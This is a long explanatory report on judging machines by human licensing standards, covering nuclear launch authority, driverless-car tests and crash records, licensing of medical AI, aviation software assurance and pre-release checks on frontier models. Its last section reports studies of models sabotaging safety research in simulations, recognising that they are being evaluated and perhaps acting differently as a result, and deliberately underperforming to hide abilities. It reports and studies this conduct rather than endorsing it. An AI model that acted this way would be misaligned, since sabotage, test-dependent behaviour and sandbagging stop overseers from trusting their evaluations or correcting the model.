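Several proposals would apply only to a first strike, in which the United States used nuclear weapons before an enemy did. A bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require Congress to approve any such strike. Representative Scott Peters has proposed that the defense secretary certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would require the defense secretary to certify that the order is valid and the attorney general to certify that it is legal, except when the country is under attack.

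Knight-Boyle objects that such rules may be unconstitutional, and that officials could disagree about whether an attack had begun. A defense secretary also owes his job to the president, so he may not be an independent check. If the second official were dead, unreachable or opposed, the country might be unable to respond to an attack. She concludes that sole authority may be the best arrangement available as long as nuclear weapons exist, and that only abolishing them would remove the danger.

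Dumbacher's objection about a missing official is strong against a rule that covers retaliation, but much weaker against one limited to first strikes, because there is usually time to find a deputy if no missiles are on their way. The harder problem is that a veto might make American promises to allies less believable. Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that some allies want the United States to be willing to use nuclear weapons first if an enemy does them extreme damage. She still considers limits on first strikes a promising reform, though few members of Congress have backed the bills. In one poll, 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.

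Governments have found it easier to agree on excluding AI than on setting standards for the people who decide. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set no standard of fitness for those humans.

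## Driving and medicine: machines assessed by the human standard

Some governments have begun to let machines do work in driving and medicine for which a person needs a licence. Before allowing this, they have to decide what a machine must show, and the obvious starting point is what a person must show.

### What a licence tests and what it assumes

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) turn this idea into a method in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*. The regulator lists what the human licence tests, then works out how to test the same things in a machine. For a pilot, the list would include physical skill, knowledge of flying and of the regulations, and a sense of which rules matter most. For instance, if a drone is about to crash, its operator should let it enter a forbidden but empty area rather than fall on a town.

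A simulator can test a machine's physical skill much as it tests a person's, but a machine's knowledge has to be tested differently. Written examinations work for people because they can't memorise everything and have to reason out some of the answers. A computer could memorise the whole subject and be unable to apply any of it. Fisher and colleagues would instead put the machine in situations it can handle only by applying the knowledge, or prove mathematically that it always behaves correctly.

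The regulator then lists what examiners take for granted when they license a pilot. They do not check that the pilot has common sense, wants to stay alive, or knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts. An experienced person may also recognise an unfamiliar noise as a bad sign. Nearly all adults have these traits, and it is usually obvious when someone lacks them. A machine could lack any of them and still pass every test designed for people. However, examiners would not need to check an autopilot for a big ego.

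Even the wish to stay alive is not universal among pilots, as the Germanwings crash showed, but it is common enough for airlines to rely on. The method's weakness is that nobody can be sure the list of assumptions is complete. People seldom notice abilities that everyone around them shares, so a regulator may discover an omission only when a machine does something no licensed person would do.

### Google's driving test in Nevada

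In May 2012, officials from Nevada's motor vehicle department gave something close to an ordinary driving test to a Toyota Prius that Google had converted to drive itself. They rode in the car through Las Vegas. It passed, and Nevada issued its first licence for testing a driverless car on public roads.

Records that the journalist Mark Harris obtained two years later show that Google chose the test route and set limits on the weather and road conditions. Its engineers also had to take control of the car twice during the drive, and a learner would normally fail if the examiner had to do that.

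Nevada reduced the danger of this leniency by requiring two people in the car during later testing. But even a strict test drive would have shown little about how the car would behave elsewhere. Examiners can learn about a human learner's driving from a short test because she has spent years watching traffic as a pedestrian and passenger, and will probably drive on the next street much as she did on the last. The officials had no such reason to trust the Prius on roads it had not driven on.

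### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, the phrase comes from the law on human driving. It describes a higher standard than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

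Courts usually apply this standard to one piece of driving after the event, but the government has to apply it in advance to a vehicle's driving in general. The ten draft principles that the department published for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026) define careful and competent driving by how a vehicle behaves. Among other things, it should obey traffic laws and temporary restrictions such as roadworks, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and respond safely to instructions from the emergency services. Under one principle specific to machines, a vehicle should drive itself only within the limits its makers designed it for.

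Two government agencies have already adapted the framework that examiners use to test human drivers, initially to assess commercial trials. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter standard for lane-keeping systems, under which the car would have to drive as well as someone who qualifies to train as a driving examiner.

Some people who responded to the British government wanted a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department decided against one because no company has driven far enough in Britain to show that it meets it. About 1,600 people a year die on British roads, or one for roughly every 200 million miles driven. By the 3/*n* rule, a company would need about 600 million miles without a death to show that its cars had a lower death rate than average.

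Without a target, the department has to assume that vehicles which behave well in tests will also be safe in general use. For human drivers, this assumption is based on long experience with people who passed the same kind of test. It is not entirely reliable even for people, since airline pilots who handled familiar emergencies well did worse when Casner's team surprised them.

Opinions also differ on whether the benchmark is high enough. In an earlier consultation, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it. Some considered it unambitious for machines that never get tired, while companies objected that nobody had defined a higher one. A planned United Nations regulation uses the same benchmark but adds requirements that learner drivers do not face. The developer must present a safety case, show that its organisation manages safety properly, and report on how its vehicles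 perform in service.

The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) says the consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026 and the final principles should go to Parliament in 2027. Companies have been able to apply for permits to run driverless taxi services since May 2026. But the British company Wayve runs London's first robotaxis with Uber under ordinary private-hire licences, so each must have a human driver (Popa, 2026).

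### Waymo's crash record

Far more evidence comes from the United States, where Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest driverless taxi service. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

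| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals here leave out any error in the human benchmark. They are wide for serious injuries because Waymo had only three such crashes, but even the lower end is a large improvement.

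Waymo made this comparison itself, using the methods of a peer-reviewed paper by its own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. It publishes the data so others can check the results. The crash counts come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator.

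An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found fewer crashes over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. The institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer that caused injuries. The overall reduction was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and the crash rate in Austin was 4 per cent higher than for humans, though the sample there was small. Companies must report many minor bumps that human drivers would not, so the researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported to the police.

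Human drivers also fail to report many injuries. Waymo therefore raises its human benchmark for injury crashes, assuming that 32 per cent of them are never reported to the police. This adjustment makes Waymo look safer, but without it the reduction would only fall from 82 to about 74 per cent.

A more important criticism is that Waymo compares its cars with average drivers, whereas the British standard is a careful driver. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. But if careful drivers had half the average rate of serious crashes, they would have had about 29 over this distance, compared with Waymo's three. Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but a study of insurance claims by the insurer Swiss Re, with Waymo, found that they had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in recent models.

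The comparison is also limited to surface streets, excluding freeways, and to cities with hardly any snow. Waymo's staff can advise a car remotely when it encounters something unusual, so the record reflects the performance of the cars and staff together. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough. The United States has roughly one road death per 80 million miles driven, so average drivers would have had only three or four deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have covered.

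### School buses and closed roads

Waymo's cars have a low crash rate, but they have still made mistakes that would worry a driving examiner. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. The Austin school district recorded 19 violations of this rule by Waymo cars. In one, a car stopped and then moved off while a student was still crossing.

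In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars, though it said it had installed a software fix the month before. Such a recall is a formal notice of a defect and does not require the cars to return to a garage. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the reported fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

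Roadworks caused similar trouble. Earlier in 2026, Waymo suspended freeway trips and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents involving closed construction zones, as described in Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* Waymo later resumed the trips, but on 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction closure on Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

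California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". The ban will last until the company shows it has corrected the problem, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other cities.

Waymo also issued two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and its remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed them by hand, and Waymo was still working on a fix at the end of November.

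Estimates from surveys of bus drivers suggest that American motorists also pass school buses illegally, about 40 million times a year, or about once every 80,000 miles driven. Waymo's known violations are much rarer per mile, though nobody has counted them in the same way. The recalls therefore don't show that Waymo is more dangerous than human drivers.

People and Waymo's cars may commit these violations for different reasons, however. A person who drives past a bus usually hasn't noticed it or is in a hurry, and a fine may change her behaviour. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for the buses and then sometimes drove on, which suggests that the software misjudged when it was safe to go. A driving test does not check whether a learner understands why she should wait for a child to finish crossing. Fisher and colleagues warned about this sort of untested human ability, and a low average crash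 rate can hide its absence.

### New software and shared faults

A driving licence is based on the assumption that the person who passed the test is the same person who will be driving next year. Waymo keeps changing its software, and its crash figures combine all the versions. If a new version behaves differently in some situation, the miles that earlier versions drove are no longer evidence of how the car handles that situation.

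A new version judged only by its own record would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it was safer than the average human driver. This follows from the 3/*n* rule, since human drivers have 0.21 such crashes per million miles on Waymo's routes. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so this might take only a few weeks, but the public would share the road with the new version in the meantime. To show the same for deaths, the new version would need about 240 million miles without one, nearly as many as Waymo has driven since it began.

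When engineers update the software, they can run the old and new versions through the same recorded situations and look for differences. Waymo assesses each version before releasing it. If the change is small and well understood, most of the earlier evidence still counts. That judgment rests on an argument about the software, which can be wrong. Waymo said it had fixed the school-bus problem, but the violations continued, and the regulator is now investigating why.

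Shared software also means that one fault can affect many cars at once, which is called a common-cause failure in reactors and aircraft. If Waymo's software misreads a road sign, thousands of cars may make the same mistake on the same day, whereas a human taxi driver's colleagues probably wouldn't repeat hers.

In a mild example from December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. The cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that the answers were delayed. Remote staff were a useful safeguard when a single car needed help, but not when the same event affected hundreds.

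A successful correction to shared software reaches every car, just as a fault does, whereas human drivers cannot all be retrained overnight. For ordinary crashes, which happen one at a time, this advantage probably outweighs the danger of shared faults. The danger is greater for rare events that affect a whole city, and a record of average crashes contains little information about those.

### Licensing medical AI

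In medicine, researchers have proposed a licence much closer to the kind humans hold. America's Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves medical software, but its rules work best for a product that does one job and comes from one company, such as software that finds suspicious spots on lung scans. A chatbot that advises on almost any illness may combine a model from one company with modifications by another and additions by a third.

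In November 2025, Eric Bressman and colleagues suggested in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that regulators license clinical AI systems much as they license clinicians. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes the proposal.

| Stage | Doctor or nurse | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Accredited degree and national examinations | Tests of each ability it will need |
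| Supervised practice | Clinical training | A trial in accredited hospitals |
| Scope | Approved services, patients and degree of independence | Approved functions, patients and degree of independence |
| Local permission | Hospital grants and can withdraw privileges | Hospital committee approves, monitors and can switch off the system |
| Renewal | Continuing education and periodic tests | Updated tests every year and reports on clinical results |
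| Discipline | Fines, retraining, suspension or loss of licence | Probation, compulsory corrections, suspension or loss of licence |

Under the proposal, a federal board would ideally oversee the scheme so that developers would not have to apply to 50 states. Liability would depend on how independently the system worked. The supervising clinician and hospital would be liable for a system with a restricted licence or a risky function. The developer would become liable as the system gained independence, for example on low-risk tasks.

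The examination would be the easiest stage for an AI system to pass. In 2023 a Google model scored 86.5 per cent on questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, which people need about 60 per cent to pass. But in 2025 Suhana Bedi and colleagues took 68 medical questions and replaced each correct answer with "none of the other answers". A candidate who understood the medicine should still have ruled out the wrong options. Six models' scores fell by 9 to 38 percentage points, which suggests the models had relied partly on familiar patterns. Models designed to reason at length lost the least, so the problem may be shrinking.

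A model that can identify a condition may also fail to help a patient do so. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave language models written descriptions of ten medical cases, and the models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. Members of the public who consulted the same models about these cases named one less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than people who used other sources of their choice. Some users left out important details, and some did not follow good advice. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions, but the study is a strong argument for supervised trials with real patients.

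Supervision also has a weakness. A senior doctor supervising a trainee sees a few dozen patients and can ask the trainee to explain her thinking. A doctor who approves hundreds of AI recommendations a day may stop reading them carefully, especially if nearly all are correct. Under the proposed liability rules, she would also share the blame for errors in a system she did not build and cannot inspect.

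Annual renewal might also be too infrequent. A doctor's knowledge changes gradually, so a test every few years can be enough, but a developer could replace a model the week after it passed, and patients would use an untested version for most of the year. A safer rule would require a new test after every substantial change, though regulators would have to decide which changes were substantial.

Discipline would work differently too. A doctor who could lose her licence, and with it her living, has a reason to be careful even when nobody is watching. A penalty on software can encourage care only through the company that owns it. Suspension would also be more disruptive. If a board suspends one doctor, her colleagues can see her patients, but if hundreds of hospitals depended on the same model, the board might hesitate to suspend it.

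### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah went beyond proposals in January 2026, when it announced a 12-month trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* describes Doctronic as the first AI that can legally prescribe routine refills.

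The software can renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it, but it cannot start a new treatment, change an existing one or supply controlled drugs. The trial has three phases, and in the first a clinician must authorise every renewal. At launch, doctors were due to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. If all 250 were correct, the 3/*n* rule would show only that the error rate for that class was below about one in 83.

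Doctronic says its system agrees with doctors' treatment plans 99 per cent of the time, Deseret News (2026) reported. That figure came from 500 urgent-care cases, and planning urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety, because the doctor may be wrong and one disagreement in 100 could be trivial or fatal.

About three months into the trial, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also reports that the cases where the software and clinicians disagreed carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The trial was still in its first phase, so these results describe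 the software and a clinician working together and are weak evidence of what the software would do alone.

On 20 April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the trial, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). The board argued that it was best placed to judge such a system. Its members have expertise, but they also have an interest in the outcome because the software might partly replace their profession.

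Other governments are undecided about whether a machine can hold a licence. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* explains that state laws generally assume the holder is human. Since January 2026, Oregon has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title. A pharmacy in another state may not know whether to accept a renewal from Utah's trial. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would let AI prescribe drugs if the FDA had approved the system and the state allowed it.

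In May 2026 Utah's AI office considered whether the software should have to see a patient's existing medical records before renewing a prescription. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the benefits of access with the information human prescribers normally have, which is often incomplete. A doctor who notices that something is missing can phone a colleague or ask the patient to come in, and she is licensed on the assumption that she will know when to do so. That difference may justify demanding more of the software, even though doctors renew prescriptions without seeing every record.

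## Aviation regulators: AI certified as equipment, not as crew

Aviation regulators treat AI as equipment, whereas some researchers would license clinical AI much as states license doctors. A company that wants to put an AI system into an aircraft must meet the rules for autopilots and fuel gauges, and passing a pilot's simulator check would not be enough.

### How regulators approve equipment

Engineers first list the ways an aircraft's systems could fail and classify each failure by the harm it could do. The class sets the highest acceptable frequency for that failure. It also sets the design assurance level, which determines how carefully developers must write and check any software involved.

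| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest accepted frequency | Level | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion hours | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew close to its limits | 1 in 10 million hours | B | 69 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 hours | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 hours | D | 26 |
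| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | 0 |

Regulators arrived at the figure of one in a billion by a rough calculation. At the time, airliners had a serious accident about once in a million flying hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one in 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided the risk equally among them, which gave one in a billion hours for each. If airlines flew 5,000 aircraft of one type for 60,000 hours each, they could expect 0.3 occurrences of such a failure over the fleet's life. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely.

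For a pump or a sensor, engineers can estimate the failure rate from the records of similar parts. Software fails because somebody made a mistake, not because it wears out, and no feasible amount of testing can confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Regulators therefore ask for a disciplined process for software instead of a failure rate, and the process becomes more demanding as the hazard gets worse.

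Developers must write down what the software should do, trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and trace all the code back to a requirement. At Level A, someone other than the author must do many of the checks. Testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose the software allows reverse thrust only if there is weight on the wheels and either the wheels are spinning or the aircraft is below ten feet. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough to show that each condition can change the result.

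Formal proof is optional, and most developers rely on reviews and tests. Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in critical software, report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) that this has worked remarkably well. They know of no accident to a modern aircraft in which the software failed to meet its requirements. In the accidents that did happen, the requirements were wrong or had missed a hazard, so proving that the code met them would not have prevented the accidents.

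### Why learned systems fit badly

To build a system that finds the runway in camera pictures, a conventional programmer would break the task into smaller requirements and write code for each. A neural network developer instead runs a training program that uses many labelled pictures to adjust thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's answers are good. Nobody can then identify which weights meet a particular requirement, such as finding the runway when it is wet.

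According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, the central problem is that engineers cannot trace a neural network's behaviour back to its requirements and may be unable to list the strange ways in which it could fail. They can check that the aircraft's computer runs the network correctly, because that part is ordinary software. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise does not help much either, because the code mostly multiplies and adds. A few pictures can exercise every line and reveal almost nothing about how the network will respond to other pictures.

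Proof can help with small networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. Its engineers had compressed a two-gigabyte table of advice into 45 networks of 300 artificial neurons each. The researchers proved that 42 of these would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching within certain distances. They also found inputs for which one network gave wrong advice. The networks took only five numbers, such as distance and speed, so it was easy to state what they should do. Nobody can specify in the same way which arrangements of pixels show a runway.

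### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with learning assurance, a set of planned checks on the data and the training. The checks are meant to give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors and that the model will work on data it has not seen.

For the runway camera, developers would first define the types of runway, weather and light in which the system may operate. They would collect pictures covering all of these conditions, check the labels, and keep the test pictures separate from the training pictures. After training, they would measure how well the model handled the test pictures and whether small disturbances, such as glare or a dirty lens, made it perform worse. Finally, they would check that the version installed in the aircraft behaved like the one they had tested. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities,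 EASA (2026) explains that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

Regulators do something similar with pilots. They cannot look inside a trainee's head to see what she has learned, so they approve the school and the syllabus as well as testing her. Learning assurance is therefore more like licensing people than the word "equipment" suggests.

Testing alone cannot show that an AI system that examines pictures during a landing approach meets the target for catastrophic failures, which is one in a billion hours. Suppose the system handles a million independent test pictures without a serious error. By the 3/*n* rule, its error rate could still be as high as three pictures in a million. If it examined ten pictures a second during the last minute of an approach, it could make a serious error on about one approach in 560. Errors would probably cluster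 in a few approaches, and other instruments might catch them, but that rate is still very far from the target. Whether the test pictures represent everything the aircraft will meet is also a matter of judgement.

EASA's proposed rules are cautious for this reason. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, the agency explains that it would at first limit how critical an AI system's function may be and would forbid safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Developers could retrain a model on the ground and install the new version through a controlled process, which would avoid some of the problems that software changes cause for driverless cars.

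EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems cooperate with people and may act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems work with little or no human intervention. FOR-DEC AI, a Level 1 type of product, organises information and compares options for a crew with a problem. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, stresses that the pilot still decides. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expected no approvals at Level 2 or above before 2035, and none until 2050 for systems that humans cannot override. Machines able to do the work will probably exist long before then, so the need for assurance may delay their use.

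EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It sets general standards for AI that assists or cooperates with people, and a second proposal will apply them to particular parts of aviation. Comments on the first closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance on Level 3, including operations with no human present, and took comments until 12 August.

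The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work. This demand is consistent with the rest of aviation, even though pilots have jobs to protect and their own reasoning can't be inspected either. The association is asking that AI meet the same standard as other equipment, and engineers can explain how an ordinary autopilot works.

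### "Avoid Personification"

The FAA has made the distinction between equipment and crew an explicit principle. In its roadmap, under the heading "Avoid Personification", the FAA tells regulators and developers to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer, not a human. AI can perform the functions of an autopilot, but it cannot be a copilot or part of crew resource management. The FAA also avoids writing about "trust" in AI.

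One reason is that when a machine takes over a task from a pilot, responsibility for doing it safely moves to the machine's designers, unless the law assigns it elsewhere. Calling the machine a copilot could suggest that it is responsible for its own mistakes.

The FAA's other reason is that machines fail differently from people. A pilot who thinks of an AI system as a colleague may expect it to get confused as a person would, and to correct itself when she argues with it. The FAA wants her to learn the system's modes and malfunctions instead, as she does with an autopilot. This is good advice even for a system that can converse, because fluent replies could make its limits harder to notice.

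Europe's regulator, EASA, is less strict about language and writes of "human-AI teaming", but the practical difference is smaller than it sounds because EASA also expects people to remain responsible. Responsibility will be harder to assign when there is no pilot on board. In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong argues that regulators of air taxis must certify that a machine works and also define its authority, such as whether it may choose a new route in mid-air.

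Equipment can already do a pilot's whole job for a short time. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020, can choose an airport, radio controllers and land a small aircraft if the pilot collapses. In December 2025 it landed a King Air in Colorado after the cabin lost pressure. Autoland uses conventional software and is not licensed as a pilot. The FAA's principle therefore allows machines to do pilots' work if engineers can specify the work and show that the machine does it.

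Nobody has settled how to show this for learned systems. The FAA expects its existing rules to be adequate, but in 2024 it thought that agreed methods for highly critical systems might take three to five years. It is exploring an approach in which developers argue that they have defined the right behaviour, that the system produces it, and that anything else the system does is harmless. The FAA considers the last the hardest to establish for AI. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) tries out the approach on a Level A system that helps an aircraft line up with the runway. The FAA called its roadmap a living document but does not seem to have published a second version.

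### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that the assurance of a machine can depend on the assurance of its crew. Boeing gave the aircraft software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, false readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. False readings triggered it again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, and that aircraft also crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

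MCAS used no machine learning, and it did what Boeing had specified. Bloomfield and Rushby call the crashes an egregious example of a missed hazard, because Boeing had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It classified this failure as major in normal flight and hazardous in an extreme manoeuvre, because it assumed that pilots would recognise and counteract the movement within about four seconds. The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic ones, so this assumption allowed Boeing to rely on one sensor.

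The assumption required pilots to be extremely reliable. Regulators allow a major failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours. If MCAS had activated by mistake that often, pilots would have had to save the aircraft 9,999 times in 10,000 to keep crashes to one in a billion hours. The one per cent rule for pilots' health assumes that a second pilot fails to take over one time in 100. If pilots had failed that often when MCAS activated by mistake, it would have caused a crash every 10 million hours, 100 times the target rate.

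Boeing had evidence that pilots might not react so quickly. Congressional investigators found that one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the outcome catastrophic. According to the NTSB, Boeing's later simulator tests reproduced the nose-down movement but not the alarms that a faulty sensor would also set off. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

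After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime, even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Before the MAX returned to service in late 2020, Boeing made MCAS compare readings from both sensors, and the FAA required pilots to train for the failure in a simulator.

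This mistake could recur with an AI adviser. If its developer assumes that pilots will notice bad advice, the system falls into a lower hazard class and needs less evidence. But crews fail to notice or respond to nearly half of their own errors on ordinary flights, and they may be worse at spotting a plausible error by a machine that is usually right. EASA acknowledges that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Regulators would need to measure how often pilots catch the system's mistakes when they are not expecting any.

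### Guards, and systems without a defined job

Bloomfield and Rushby apply aviation's lessons to AI more generally. Safety engineers start by describing where a system will operate and what it should do. They look for hazards, write safety requirements, and check that the requirements cover the hazards. They then specify the design, verify it and assemble the safety case. Learned systems are difficult to specify and verify. With a general-purpose model, even the earlier steps are difficult, because its developer doesn't know where people will use it. The FAA avoids that problem by certifying whole aircraft, engines and propellers, and approving software only as part of them.

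Bloomfield and Rushby make the same criticism of "guaranteed safe" AI, a research programme that Russell helped to propose. It would combine a model of the world, a formal safety specification and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification. They find the programme more promising than testing alone, but they think it neglects searching for hazards and checking requirements, where aviation has had its failures.

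When engineers cannot assure a component, they can add a simpler backup that checks its output and overrides it if the output is unsafe. Reactor protection systems do this by monitoring a few measurements, such as pressure and temperature, without modelling everything in the core. A backup for the runway camera might order the aircraft to climb away whenever its position strayed outside set limits. The FAA asks why, if the backup is so safe, it should not do the whole job. This one could not, because it can only order a climb and the aircraft also has to land.

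If the camera system made a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and the guard independently missed one error in a million, the pair would meet the target of one in a billion hours. But if both relied on the same faulty sensor, the guard would fail when the camera system did, and the calculation would not hold. Engineers also have to define what is unsafe. They can do that for an aircraft's height or a reactor's pressure, but no short list of measurements separates a general-purpose model's safe answers from its dangerous ones. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend that developers examine representative uses in detail to identify the hazards of each.

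## Frontier AI models: human controls applied to general-purpose AI

Aviation regulators can reject an AI system that has no defined job. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, never have one, because the same model may write software, advise a patient and run experiments for the company that made it. Their developers therefore rely largely on controls that resemble those for people. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a study based partly on 25 expert interviews, describes auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The equivalents for a pilot are simulator checks, monitoring by the other pilot and accident investigations. Fitness-for-duty rules are mostly irrelevant because alcohol, fatigue and ageing don't affect models.

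### Checks before release

Before releasing a model, developers run many tests on it, called evaluations. Some measure what the model can do, such as finding a security flaw in a program, and others measure what it tends to do, such as cheating when a task is too hard. To test conduct, researchers often simulate a workplace. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had models act as research assistants in an imaginary AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The researchers also examined how well the models could tell a simulation from real use, because a model that behaved well only in simulations would still pass the test.

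Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people oversee AI are weakening. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. That does not mean that it always decided it was, or that it behaved differently as a result.

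A pilot also knows when an examiner is checking her, but this does limited harm because a simulator check mostly measures whether she can fly the manoeuvre. Casner's experiments suggest that expecting an engine failure makes it easier to handle, but a pilot who cannot control the aircraft on one engine will fail even if she expects it. A check reveals much less about whether she skips checklists on ordinary flights, so airlines also use recorded flight data and observers whose reports are not used to punish pilots. She also has a strong reason to be at least as careful in the air as in the simulator, since a real crash could kill her. Nobody has shown that a model has any comparable reason. Evaluation awareness therefore undermines tests of how a model behaves more than tests of what it can do, although a model could also hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly.

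Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. An investigator with tools that partly read the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that this awareness shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objected that the company had not reported how far, or in which direction, the model's behaviour changed. A model that suspects a test might behave better to please the examiner, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

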